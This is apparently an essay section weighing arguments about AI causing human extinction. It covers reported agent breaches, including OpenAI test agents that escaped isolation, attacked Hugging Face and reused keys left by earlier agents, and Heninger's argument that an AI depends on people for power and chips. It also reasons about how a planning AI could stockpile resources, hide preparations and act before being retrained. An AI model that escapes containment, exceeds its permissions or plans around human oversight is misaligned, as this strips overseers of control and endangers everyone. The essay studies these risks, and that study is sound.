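Some attacks that the press calls autonomous probably don't belong in this section, because an agent can work without supervision and still be doing the harm that a person launched it to do. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity had blocked an agent looking for its cloud-computing credentials, while related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies. Calling the agent autonomous leaves open who sent it. Spain's data protection authority has also reported a breach by an agent acting on its own, but Help Net Security quotes its deputy director as warning that the information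 comes from the affected organization and needs further analysis.

### What the cases mean for the autonomy objection

According to the autonomy objection, AI systems do what people build, prompt and permit them to do. OpenAI built these agents and prompted them to hack something, but it did not permit them to attack Hugging Face, and the test's instructions ruled out other routes to the flag. If weak isolation counted as permission, almost any escape would be permitted, and the objection would no longer reassure anyone.

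The attack also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people can keep a capable system from becoming powerful by controlling what it has access to. OpenAI tried to limit the agents' access, but they obtained access that nobody had given them. But the attack was the kind of early, smaller failure that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and OpenAI changed its systems afterwards.

This case is evidence against LeCun's hope that AI systems will keep each other in check. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. But nearly all of them ran on one model, and LeCun has in mind separate systems working for different people. In a later experiment, OpenAI gave the records of the attack to a reviewing model, which flagged most of the dangerous actions. A separate system assigned to catch misconduct may therefore be much more useful than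 another copy of the misbehaving agent.

The evidence that the agents had a lasting aim is weak. They worked towards a passing score, and there is no sign that they planned anything for after the test. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent wrote that it would wait. The agents used other companies' computers to run commands and store files, but the models ran on OpenAI's machines, so ending the runs was enough to stop them. None of these cases shows an AI system surviving a shutdown.

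Some things outlasted individual agents, however. OpenAI wiped the first message board in July, but the agents that built the next one ran on a model that had trained while the first was in use. On July 19, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of the package store. No single agent had to survive or plan ahead for this to happen. Besides switching off an agent, people have to find whatever it left behind and correct the training that produced the behaviour.

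### Early signs of lost control, or ordinary failures?

One interpretation, presented in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), is that people made a series of correctable mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In OpenAI's experiments, adding the instructions and software used in its public products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems during the test. OpenAI also says that its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

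On the other reading, these incidents are early signs of AI systems escaping human control. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting around restrictions, and that this tendency grew stronger during at least one training run. In its report, OpenAI treats this as misaligned behaviour as well as a security problem, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article says the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face but would not have removed the model's tendency to get around restrictions.

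The July attack is hard to dismiss as an outlier. Impossible tasks are common in ordinary work, where files go missing and software breaks, and OpenAI admits it can't ensure that every training problem is solvable as intended. Companies also want persistent agents because they are useful. The scale of the attack may well have been unusual, but the model in the crypto wallet case took what it needed without a message board or hundreds of collaborators.

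The two readings are compatible, because a loss of control would probably involve failures of containment. They mainly differ over whether people will keep correcting such failures in time. For the extinction argument, the incidents are good evidence that training can produce harmful behaviour nobody intended, and that agents can act on it outside a laboratory. They are mixed evidence on whether people would fail to stop a system. People did stop these agents, but OpenAI took a week after the attack to realise it was responsible, and the agents were not trying to outlast its response. The incidents are almost no evidence on whether AI could kill everyone or manage without people.

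### The cases nobody reports

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the companies whose agents caused them. India's national cybersecurity agency reported in October that agents belonging to unnamed AI developers had read business records at real Indian organizations. According to *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, none of the organizations had noticed until the developers told them. Such cases may never become public if developers don't look for them or don't disclose what they find.

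California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had admitted to the state's attorney general that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The figure comes from one side of a lawsuit and doesn't show how serious each case was.

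No one can turn the 80 incidents into a rate without knowing how many runs OpenAI conducted and how many it searched. If there were a million runs, 80 would be one in 12,500, but the true number could be much higher if monitoring missed most cases. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because a company that searches its records carefully will look worse than one that doesn't. The incidents people discover also probably overrepresent noisy or careless agents. The agents in July crashed a server and left their messages in a shared store, so their discovery doesn't show how often a more careful agent goes unnoticed.

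Outside investigators could reduce this problem if they had enough access. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that lets METR, Apollo Research and two other groups examine its internal systems, according to Inc. Russia. Apollo can study only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material. The Decoder reports that METR has asked for investigations to also cover whether an agent would have done something worse under different circumstances. That question was outside the scope of the Hugging Face inquiry.

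## What AI needs from people: electricity, cooling and hardware

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's machines, and ending their runs was enough to stop them. An AI that nobody could switch off would still need electricity, cooling and working hardware, and today people provide all three. The second main objection to the extinction argument is that an AI that killed everyone would not last long.

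### Killing everyone as a kind of suicide

Jeffrey Heninger set out the objection in an essay for the research group AI Impacts. He was responding to Yudkowsky, who had written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Heninger points out that both sides can lose such a conflict, because people operate the power stations, replace the countless parts of the grid that break, and make the replacements. If everyone died at once, the AI would lose the system that keeps it running.

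Heninger then considers four objections. One is that a clever enough AI could work out how to run the power stations and factories alone. He agrees that it might, but says it couldn't be confident without trying, and if it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never used. Another is that robots might have hands as good as ours. That would reduce the AI's risk but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still can't do most skilled jobs.

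The AI could practise beforehand. Heninger replies that people would notice this much more easily than a hidden motive, because a chip factory or a private electricity grid is hard to conceal. But the practice wouldn't have to be secret, which weakens his reply. Heninger himself worries that people might ask an AI to show that it can rebuild itself, for example by designing self-copying spacecraft. It seems likelier that a chip company would ask an AI to run its production line to save money, and most people who watched the AI learn would probably see that as progress.

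The AI could also force or persuade skilled people to work for it until it has learned what they know. Heninger thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, because the relevant people live all over the world and the AI would need all of them to cooperate. This is a good objection when recruits know what they are joining, but most workers would only have to keep doing their current jobs, like the technicians in the earlier freight-company example.

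Finally, an AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger's argument applies to an AI with long-term goals, which would need to survive to pursue them. An AI without such goals would have less reason to gather power and resources, and so less reason to kill everyone. He doesn't think this removes the danger entirely. Some people kill others and then themselves, and an AI might do something similar.

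Blair Fix, a scientist who writes the blog Economics from the Top Down, goes further, arguing that AI poses an existential risk of "precisely zero" without a body that can maintain and reproduce itself. Evolution rewards competence at surviving and reproducing, he says, and most of that competence, such as digesting food, involves no conscious thought. ChatGPT has no comparable abilities, and Fix thinks it would last a few seconds at best if people stopped repairing its servers and cut the power. He allows that machines might learn to sustain themselves, but he bets that they would have to evolve the ability, perhaps from an artificial cell over a billion years.

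Fix is right that today's AI systems can't maintain themselves, but his "zero" is far too strong. Engineers have often built machines that do what organisms evolved to do, such as fly. His example of viruses, which take over the machinery of their hosts, also counts against him, because a virus can kill its host even though it has no metabolism of its own. An AI that used human industry in the same way would be maintained for as long as people kept doing their jobs.

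His estimate of a few seconds also combines a power cut with the end of repairs. A server without backup power stops almost at once in a power cut, but it can run for a long time after its last repair.

### What would fail if everyone disappeared

Suppose that everyone vanishes at noon on a weekday, nothing else is damaged, and no robot can do repairs. Nobody has ever left a modern power grid unattended, so estimates of how long cooling, fuel and power stations would last can only be rough. They are based on how such equipment normally works, and the actual times would vary a lot from site to site.

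A cooling failure leaves the least time to react. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. The pumps and fans run automatically and would probably keep going at first without people, but once they stopped, densely packed servers could overheat within minutes and would slow down or switch themselves off. Technicians usually prevent this by replacing worn pumps, cleaning filters and treating the water. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists the causes of 678 interruptions to a training job at Meta that used about 32,000 chips, and only two came from the cooling system. Without technicians, a single failed pump might shut down part of a building, while other buildings kept running.

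If the grid fails, a data center's batteries typically cover the few minutes that diesel generators need to start. The fuel on site usually lasts between one and three days, and then tanker drivers have to bring more. An AI could make the fuel last longer by switching off most of its chips. At a tenth of the normal load, a three-day supply could in theory last a month, but it would run out sooner in practice because generators burn a good deal of fuel even at low load.

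How soon an AI would need that fuel depends on the grid. Supply has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls make the fastest corrections, while people in control rooms decide which power stations to run and reroute power around broken lines. People also trim trees near power lines. The 2003 blackout that cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada began partly because trees had grown too close to lines in Ohio.

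| Type of power station | What people do | What would probably happen without them |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Move coal to the boilers and clear away ash | It would stop within a day or so, perhaps beside a coal pile big enough for weeks |
| Gas | Run the wells and pipelines, and restart the station after faults | It would run for hours or days, until a fault or a drop in gas pressure |
| Nuclear | Supervise the reactor and refuel it every 18 months to two years | Safety systems would shut it down after a fault or a grid failure, long before the fuel ran out |
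| Hydroelectric | Clear debris, adjust the gates and maintain the turbines | It might run for weeks or months if it could operate apart from the wider grid |
| Wind and solar | Repair equipment and balance its changing output | The equipment could work for years, but most of it disconnects when the grid goes down |

Power stations also depend on each other. When one stops, the others have to replace its output, and if they can't, they disconnect to prevent damage. Without people, most of a large grid would therefore probably lose power within days, and perhaps within hours, with some areas around dams lasting longer.

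Data centres could make this worse. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, tens of thousands of chips sometimes started or stopped drawing power at once. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the project, describes sudden changes in power demand of tens of megawatts, which stretched the limits of the grid even with people operating it. An AI that understood the danger could change its power use more gradually.

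Network equipment would fail piece by piece. A large cluster connects its chips with cables, switches and optical transceivers, small parts that turn electrical signals into light. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 chips in which each link lasts five years on average. At that rate, a cluster with 100,000 links would lose one roughly every 26 minutes. Without technicians to replace the parts, nearly a fifth of the links would have failed after a year.

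This would soon make it very hard to train a large model across the whole cluster, since one failure can halt the entire job. It would do much less damage to an AI that had already finished training, because one copy may need only a few chips in the same server.

### How long the chips would last

Most AI runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which AI Impacts expects to last about five to seven years. Meta's records allow a separate estimate. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 of these chips and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes 148 of them to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the fast memory packaged with each one, for a total of 220. The yearly rate is then

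16,384 chips × 54 days ≈ 2,424 chip-years

220 ÷ 2,424 ≈ 9% a year

Meta's report lists faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the interruptions, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The count is probably right, because the counts add up to 419 and the percentages don't add up to 100. Using the percentage instead would lower the yearly rate to about 8%.

If nobody repaired or replaced anything and 9% of the remaining chips failed each year, the share still working after t years would be 0.91^t. After five years, 62% would still work, or about 10,200 chips in a fleet of 16,384. Half would have failed after a little over seven years.

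This is only a rough guide, mainly because an interruption doesn't always mean a chip has died. Some faults disappear after a restart. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 chips. That is about four per chip, so most can't have been permanent.

Failure rates also change as hardware ages. Engineers often describe them with a "bathtub curve", which is high for new parts, low in the middle and high again as parts wear out. We therefore can't infer much about the fifth year from 54 days of data. *AIReSim* (2026) notes that a small proportion of servers causes most of the systematic failures, so the rate might fall once those servers were gone.

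The calculation also leaves out other parts, such as power supplies and fans, whose failure can disable a server full of working chips. But an AI that couldn't get new chips would have good reason to make its old ones last, by running them cooler and keeping some switched off as spares.

Estimates based on newer data range from about 3% to 9% of chips failing each year. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on Meta's cluster of about 32,000 chips. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the 678 interruptions occurred over about 74 days. Faulty processors and their memory caused 205 of them, or about 3% of the chips a year. Meta credits part of the improvement to fixing particular faults and quickly isolating chips that misbehave. But Salpekar and colleagues also expect a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 chips, which is nearly three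 times as many failures per chip. With the same mix of causes, the yearly rate would be back at about 9%.

Other clusters seem no more reliable. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on only 504 chips, or about 22 a year for every 100 chips, compared with about 17 interruptions of all kinds in the Llama 3 run. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites higher hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's clusters, where many of the failures needed repair by the supplier. IBM's figure covers hardware in general, so it is a pessimistic estimate for chips.

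| Failure rate | Still working after one year | Still working after five years | Left from 16,384 chips after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year (Meta's newer run) | 97% | 86% | about 14,100 |
| 9% a year (Llama 3) | 91% | 62% | about 10,200 |
| 2% a month (IBM, low end) | 78% | 30% | about 4,900 |
| 5% a month (IBM, high end) | 54% | 5% | about 750 |

On any of these estimates, power would run out long before chips did, so a shortage of chips would be a serious problem only for an AI that had already found a lasting source of electricity. If the grid failed immediately and the generators ran out of fuel after three days, a fleet losing 9% a year would by then have lost about 12 of its 16,384 chips. Even in the worst row, the 750 chips still working could in principle run more than a hundred copies of a model that needed four chips, as long as they were close enough together.

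Data centres still need people even when software can recover from most interruptions. In the Llama 3 report, software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and engineers had to make a significant intervention only three times in 54 days. The software restarted jobs and worked around broken parts, but it couldn't build a replacement, drive a fuel tanker or repair a power line, and it relied on a fully staffed electricity grid the whole time.

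### Making new chips

An AI with its own electricity supply would eventually need new chips, which are among the hardest things people make. Workers have to mine quartz, purify it into silicon, slice the silicon into thin wafers, and print and etch billions of components onto them. Each step needs its own machines and chemicals, which other factories have to make.

A few companies control the most difficult steps in making advanced chips. *The Silicon Leash*, a post on a personal blog, says that every advanced chip depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. Companies such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea own the factories that use them. Each factory costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build.

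Heninger is more worried about what the workers know. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that nobody has written down. For example, a technician might be able to tell from a slight change in the results that a machine needs cleaning, without being able to state a rule for it. Engineers learn such things through apprenticeship and experience, and Heninger notes that other organizations have found it difficult to copy this knowledge. An AI that had read every manual would still lack it, and couldn't learn it from people if it had killed them all.

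Readers of the version on the LessWrong forum, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, were less impressed. One doubted that people have any know-how that a future AI couldn't recover, provided the AI could see and handle objects as well as people do and knew that people had once managed the task. This is plausible in the long run, but recovering a skill takes experiments, which require time and working equipment.

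An AI might also manage without the most advanced chips. Companies have organized the industry to make enormous numbers of chips cheaply, but an AI with nobody to sell to could accept slower methods and cruder chips. But older designs would need more electricity for the same work, and even a crude chip factory needs pure materials and precise tools. If the AI lost 9% of its fleet each year, half would be gone in a little over seven years. Companies take three to five years to build one advanced factory even with the world economy supplying the parts, and an AI working alone would probably need much longer.

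### What the argument rules out

Heninger's argument is strongest against a sudden extinction caused by an AI that plans far ahead. An AI that cares about what happens over thousands of years would lose little by waiting another decade, but it could lose everything if its power supply failed in the first week.

Even such an AI might take the risk if waiting were also dangerous. Suppose it gives itself a 20% chance of surviving alone if it kills everyone now, and a 90% chance if it first spends ten years preparing. It would then do better to prepare, but if it expects its developers to discover its real aims next week and retrain it, acting now may look better than waiting. Its dependence on people gives it a strong reason to delay, but that reason is weaker if it expects people to stop it in the meantime.

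In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for at least some time, and thought the interesting question was how long. He complained that Heninger had not tried to "think from the AI's perspective" by imagining that he faced these problems himself and wanted to solve them. Byrnes thought the essay therefore missed obvious ways to reduce several difficulties and overstated them.

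An AI that expected the grid to fail could arrange beforehand for a site with solar panels and batteries. It could plan to run a few thousand chips instead of millions, and collect spares from abandoned data centres. Before an attack, it could hire people to build the site, and they would have no reason to think it was anything but a well-protected data centre. After the attack, it would have to rely on robots to repair the site and one another, so its survival would increasingly depend on how good those robots were. Byrnes's criticism of the idea that an AI would shut down within days is therefore fair, but it doesn't show that the AI could keep going for decades.

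The argument also does little to rule out a takeover in which people stay alive. An AI that controlled governments could keep engineers, miners and truck drivers at work by paying or threatening them. One of the LessWrong readers expected that the cheapest and fastest route to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some people alive, perhaps for several generations. How many people an AI would need is an open question, which Ajeya Cotra discusses in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*.

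The workers who run the power stations and chip factories could seriously harm the AI by refusing to work, so it might have to offer them something in return for their labor. But they would need to coordinate a strike, and the AI might control the channels they would use to organize it. A strike at the power stations would also cut off electricity to the strikers' own homes and hospitals. The workers would lose bargaining power as machines took over their jobs, so an AI that could safely wait would probably do so.

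An AI willing to wait could prepare openly to operate without people. Companies already want to automate factories, mines and power stations to save money, so an AI that helped them would be doing what they asked. In *AI 2027*, the attack kills everyone but comes only after robots have taken over most useful work, which is consistent with Heninger's argument. The argument gives people a reason to expect some time before extinction, and perhaps some visible signs, but those signs would look much like economic growth.

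AI's dependence on people offers the least protection against an AI that doesn't care about its own survival or misjudges what it needs. One LessWrong reader imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone told in 2023 to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil machine without thinking through the consequences, and seizes enough computers and power supplies to cause a disaster. Later it tries to contact the maintenance staff, but nobody answers, and it gradually breaks down. The reader compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. It would be odd for a system capable of such enormous harm to be foolish enough to overlook its own electricity supply. But today's AI systems have very uneven abilities. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, worked brilliantly towards a score they could probably have had already.

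Fix says that we could exploit this dependence by pulling a rogue bot's plug. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) says that authorities might cut the power to a particular group of data centres, but that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread around the world. Disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, or shutting down the internet, would also take away the electricity and communications people need to survive and fight back, and might still leave parts of the AI running.

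## Forecasts of when AI could run without people

An AI that planned ahead would have good reason not to kill everyone while it still needed human workers. How long it needed them would depend on how soon machines could do their jobs. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) gives forecasters a specific event to date: the arrival of self-sufficient AI, a population of AI systems that could go on copying itself if everyone died.

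### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

The most urgent job for AI would be to stay powered. With hardware like today's, robots would have to repair the grid, the chips and the buildings that house them, and eventually replace whatever wore out. Cotra compares this to how our bodies constantly fight decay.

The AI population would also have to make more copies of itself. At first it could run more of them on the same chips by making its software more efficient. Once those improvements ran out, it would need new hardware. Robots would then have to take over every step of chipmaking, from quartz mining onward, and build data centres and power stations.

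Growing for centuries would be even harder. The population would have to find substitutes for materials it had used up, cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra expects this to require science far beyond what people know now.

Cotra's definition also requires the machines to be in place already. Suppose AI could operate robots well enough to maintain a power station, but people still did the work. If everyone died, there might be too few robots to save the grid. Cotra wouldn't count those AIs as self-sufficient, though she thinks they might improvise a solution. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. She likes that the definition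 depends on deployment because it exposes an important disagreement between her and anyone who expects a much longer delay.

An AI could outlast humanity without meeting this definition. If it had prepared a solar-powered site with repair robots and spare chips, it might run for decades without making a new chip. At the 9% yearly failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 training run, about 15% of its chips would still work after 20 years. Cotra regards self-sufficiency as a fairly late milestone and thinks AI could take over the world while still relying on people for physical work.

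### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. In their 2026 debate in Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra's early date relies heavily on AI doing AI research. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she asks what would happen to a sector if people stopped working in it. If everyone stopped farming, for example, the tractors would stand idle and output would fall to zero. She calls machines "adequate" in a sector once they could produce something there without people, however slowly, and at "parity" once losing the machines would slow the sector more than losing the people would. She expects AI to be adequate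 at AI research within the next couple of years and to reach parity a couple of years after that. The resulting systems would probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating mines, chip plants and power stations would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in charge of them.

Lee bases his scepticism on years of reporting about robots. After visiting a university where Starship's robots were delivering lunch, he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company is much bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining 1% would take. Even after someone builds a robot with all of a person's physical abilities, Lee expects that it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million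 or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

These examples are a good reason to distrust forecasts based on an impressive demonstration. They are weaker evidence about the world Cotra expects, because human engineers developed the delivery robots and the cars, whereas she expects AI to do much of the engineering.

### Robot hands

Lee doubts that robot hardware is good enough. The human hand is full of touch sensors and can make very precise movements, whereas a robot struggles to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra thinks robots are mostly held back by their software. If she's right, better software could make existing robots much more useful.

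The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, makes the most detailed case for Lee's side. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and took about four times as long. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and Brooks argues that companies such as Tesla and Figure can't teach robots dexterity from videos, which don't record touch or force. He adds that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. He thinks the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, but he has been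 building robot hands and arms for decades.

Brooks supported his argument with 15 household challenges devised by his colleague Benjie Holson. They include gripping a knife firmly enough to spread peanut butter, and picking up a key ring and using one of the keys, according to IEEE Spectrum. Holson expected the challenges to take years, but Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months. Holson had thought that some tasks needed a sense of force and others hands with many fingers. In a comment reproduced in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he admitted he was wrong, because the robots had used only cameras and pincer grippers.

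This is strong evidence that robots can do many fiddly tasks without anything like a human hand. It's weaker evidence that they can do them reliably, because the company adapted its model to these particular tasks and an entry needs only one successful, uncut video. Some tasks were also still unclaimed when Holson announced a second round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They included peeling an orange without a tool, hanging up a dress shirt and getting through a self-closing door.

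The match experiment can also be read more hopefully. A robotics researcher who commented on Brooks's essay was impressed that the woman, who had relied on touch all her life, found a way to manage without it in about 20 seconds. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-fingered hooks, and that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Companies could also redesign machines to suit robots. Lee accepts much of this and suggests that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if the machines had bigger knobs. Hands therefore look like less of an obstacle than Brooks suggests, though a robot with bad hands would still struggle to repair old equipment that nobody had redesigned.

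### Humanoid robots shipped so far

Analysts disagree about how many humanoid robots companies shipped in 2025. The research firm Omdia counted over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), and another firm, IDC, counted about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a figure between the two.

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 and projected more than 50,000 for the year, about three times its 2025 figure. By the end of September the total had passed 38,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese report on the firm's data.

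Few of these robots do the kind of work an AI would need. In the first half of 2026, over 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. That makes about 4,000 robots for factories and warehouses. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts the half-year total at 19,100, with over 70% going to industrial or commercial use. The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, because a robot at a theme park could be counted as either entertainment or commercial use. One maker, AgiBot, expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong parks in China by the end of the year. A Counterpoint analyst quoted by ITHome says that factory and warehouse projects are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

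Lee said in the debate that rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. A threefold rise in one year is such a sign. But it would be stronger evidence if the robots were repairing pumps rather than greeting visitors at a theme park, which requires few of the skills Lee thinks robots lack.

### Growth, lifetimes and repairs

Suppose factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year. In the tenth year they make 5.12 million, which brings the total to about 10.2 million. The total passes 100 million in the fourteenth year, when they make about 82 million, close to the world's annual output of motor vehicles.

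For other growth rates, the total after n years is

Total = 10,000 × (gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1)

Here g is the number by which output multiplies each year, so g is 2 when output doubles.

| Yearly growth in output | Total after 10 years | Total passes 100 million in | Still working after 10 years, if each robot lasts 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 330,000 | year 36 | about 134,000 |
| 50% | about 1.1 million | year 22 | about 640,000 |
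| 100% | about 10.2 million | year 14 | about 7.7 million |
| 200% | about 295 million | year 10 | about 262 million |

The growth rate matters much more than the starting point. Starting with 50,000 robots a year, roughly the projection for 2026, brings the date for 100 million forward by only three years, to year 11. Keeping the original starting point but growing by 50% a year instead of 100% delays it by eight years. IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of over 510,000 in 2030, which implies growth of about 95% a year from its 2025 count. However, market researchers often overestimate young industries, and demand from buyers such as theme parks is limited.

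Lee's main worry about the robots themselves is that they break. A human body can work for decades, but he imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. The table's last column suggests that short lifetimes don't matter much while output grows quickly, because most of the robots are new. Once growth stops, however, the number of working robots eventually equals yearly output multiplied by average lifetime. At 5.12 million robots a year, that would be about 102 million if they lasted 20 years, but only about 98,000 if they lasted a week.

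Repairs would help a great deal. Ten million robots that each broke down once a week would need about 1.4 million repairs a day. If each repair took another robot two hours, and the repair robots worked 20 hours a day, about 143,000 of them, or 1.4% of the fleet, could keep up. But they'd need to be good at repairs and have a constant supply of spare parts. AgiBot, which had built 20,000 robots by September 2026, says that mass production and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" from building a prototype (Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026)).

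### How fast robots could build robots

So far, people have provided most of the labour for building robots. If robots could do that work, each new robot would add to the workforce that builds the next ones. *The industrial explosion*, a 2025 analysis from the research group Forethought, examines how quickly this could make physical industry grow.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has estimated the speed from US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. In an example with invented numbers, an economy uses $60 of machines to make $100 of goods a year, and uses up $40 of those goods as materials, energy and replacements for worn-out machines. If it turns the remaining $60 into more machines, it can make twice as much the following year. Today's economy can't grow like this because there would be no workers to run the new machines, so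 people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

With the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. Growth would be slower at first because hardly any of the necessary robots exist yet. He estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

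Binder's calculation helps show that there are enough materials and factories for rapid growth. It doesn't show that robots could do the work, because he assumes AI can already do all human cognitive work and argues separately that it could therefore operate robots. His estimate covers the period after that point, which is the part of the timeline Cotra and Lee disagree about least.

The robots' lifetimes also matter more here than in the previous example. Suppose that the robots' own labour limits growth, and that their numbers would double in a year if none wore out. With an average lifetime of ten years, they'd double about every 14 months. With an average lifetime of two years, doubling would take about three and a half years. If they lasted less than about 17 months on average, they'd wear out faster than they could replace themselves. Durability, which Lee raises as a concern, could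 therefore determine whether self-sufficiency is possible, as well as when it happens.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought discuss the case for much faster growth, with doubling times as short as a week. At that rate, 10,000 robots would become 10 million in ten weeks. This is much more speculative than Binder's yearly figure, which comes from existing production methods, because weekly doubling would need methods that nobody has demonstrated.

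### Chip plants and what their workers know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of what the workers know is tacit.

Cotra has two replies. First, companies may train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs would be profitable. Second, future AI may be able to work out an unfamiliar task from textbooks and experiments, doing it badly at first. The first reply is stronger, because Lee's example removes the experts before anyone has learned from them, whereas an AI that had spent years alongside them would start with much more knowledge than the textbooks contain.

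Lee also questions how profitable automating the plants would be. Their owners would save on salaries, but he doubts the machines would run much faster, and he suspects most of the routine work is automated already. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that efforts to build chip plants in the United States keep running into a shortage of trained workers. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to outgrow what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, which would put great pressure on companies to build more plants and find some way to staff them.

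Chip plants are already highly automated in some respects. Overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines, and technicians mostly maintain the machines and deal with faults. Operators can run many dams, wind farms and solar farms remotely, but crews still visit to make repairs, and coal and nuclear stations keep staff on site. Cotra says someone still needs to record which jobs people do and which jobs machines do across the whole chain. Without that record, neither forecaster can say how far automation has to go.

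Collier also objected that chip plants depend on thousands of more ordinary products whose makers have less reason to automate. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could take over many of the jobs involved in making them, without anyone designing a machine for each one. Her forecast therefore depends more on such robots than on the profits from automating any single factory.

### The last 1% of tasks

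Lee thinks companies will usually find it cheaper to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialized machines and hire a person for the rest. A robot bolted to a factory floor can assemble parts all day if someone brings it the parts. His other examples include loggers, miners and people who crawl under buildings to connect cables. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be there.

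Binder argues that the few tasks still left to people wouldn't hold back growth very much. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects someone to have automated those tasks by then.

But an economy could grow 20-fold in this way and still stop if everyone died. Companies have a much stronger reason to cut from 1,000 workers to ten than from ten to none. An AI that wanted to do without people would have its own reason to replace the last ten, but it would have to spend money on robots that made little commercial sense, and someone might question the spending. Binder's argument supports Cotra's view of how fast an automated industry could expand much more than her view of when it could run without human workers.

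### How many people an AI would need

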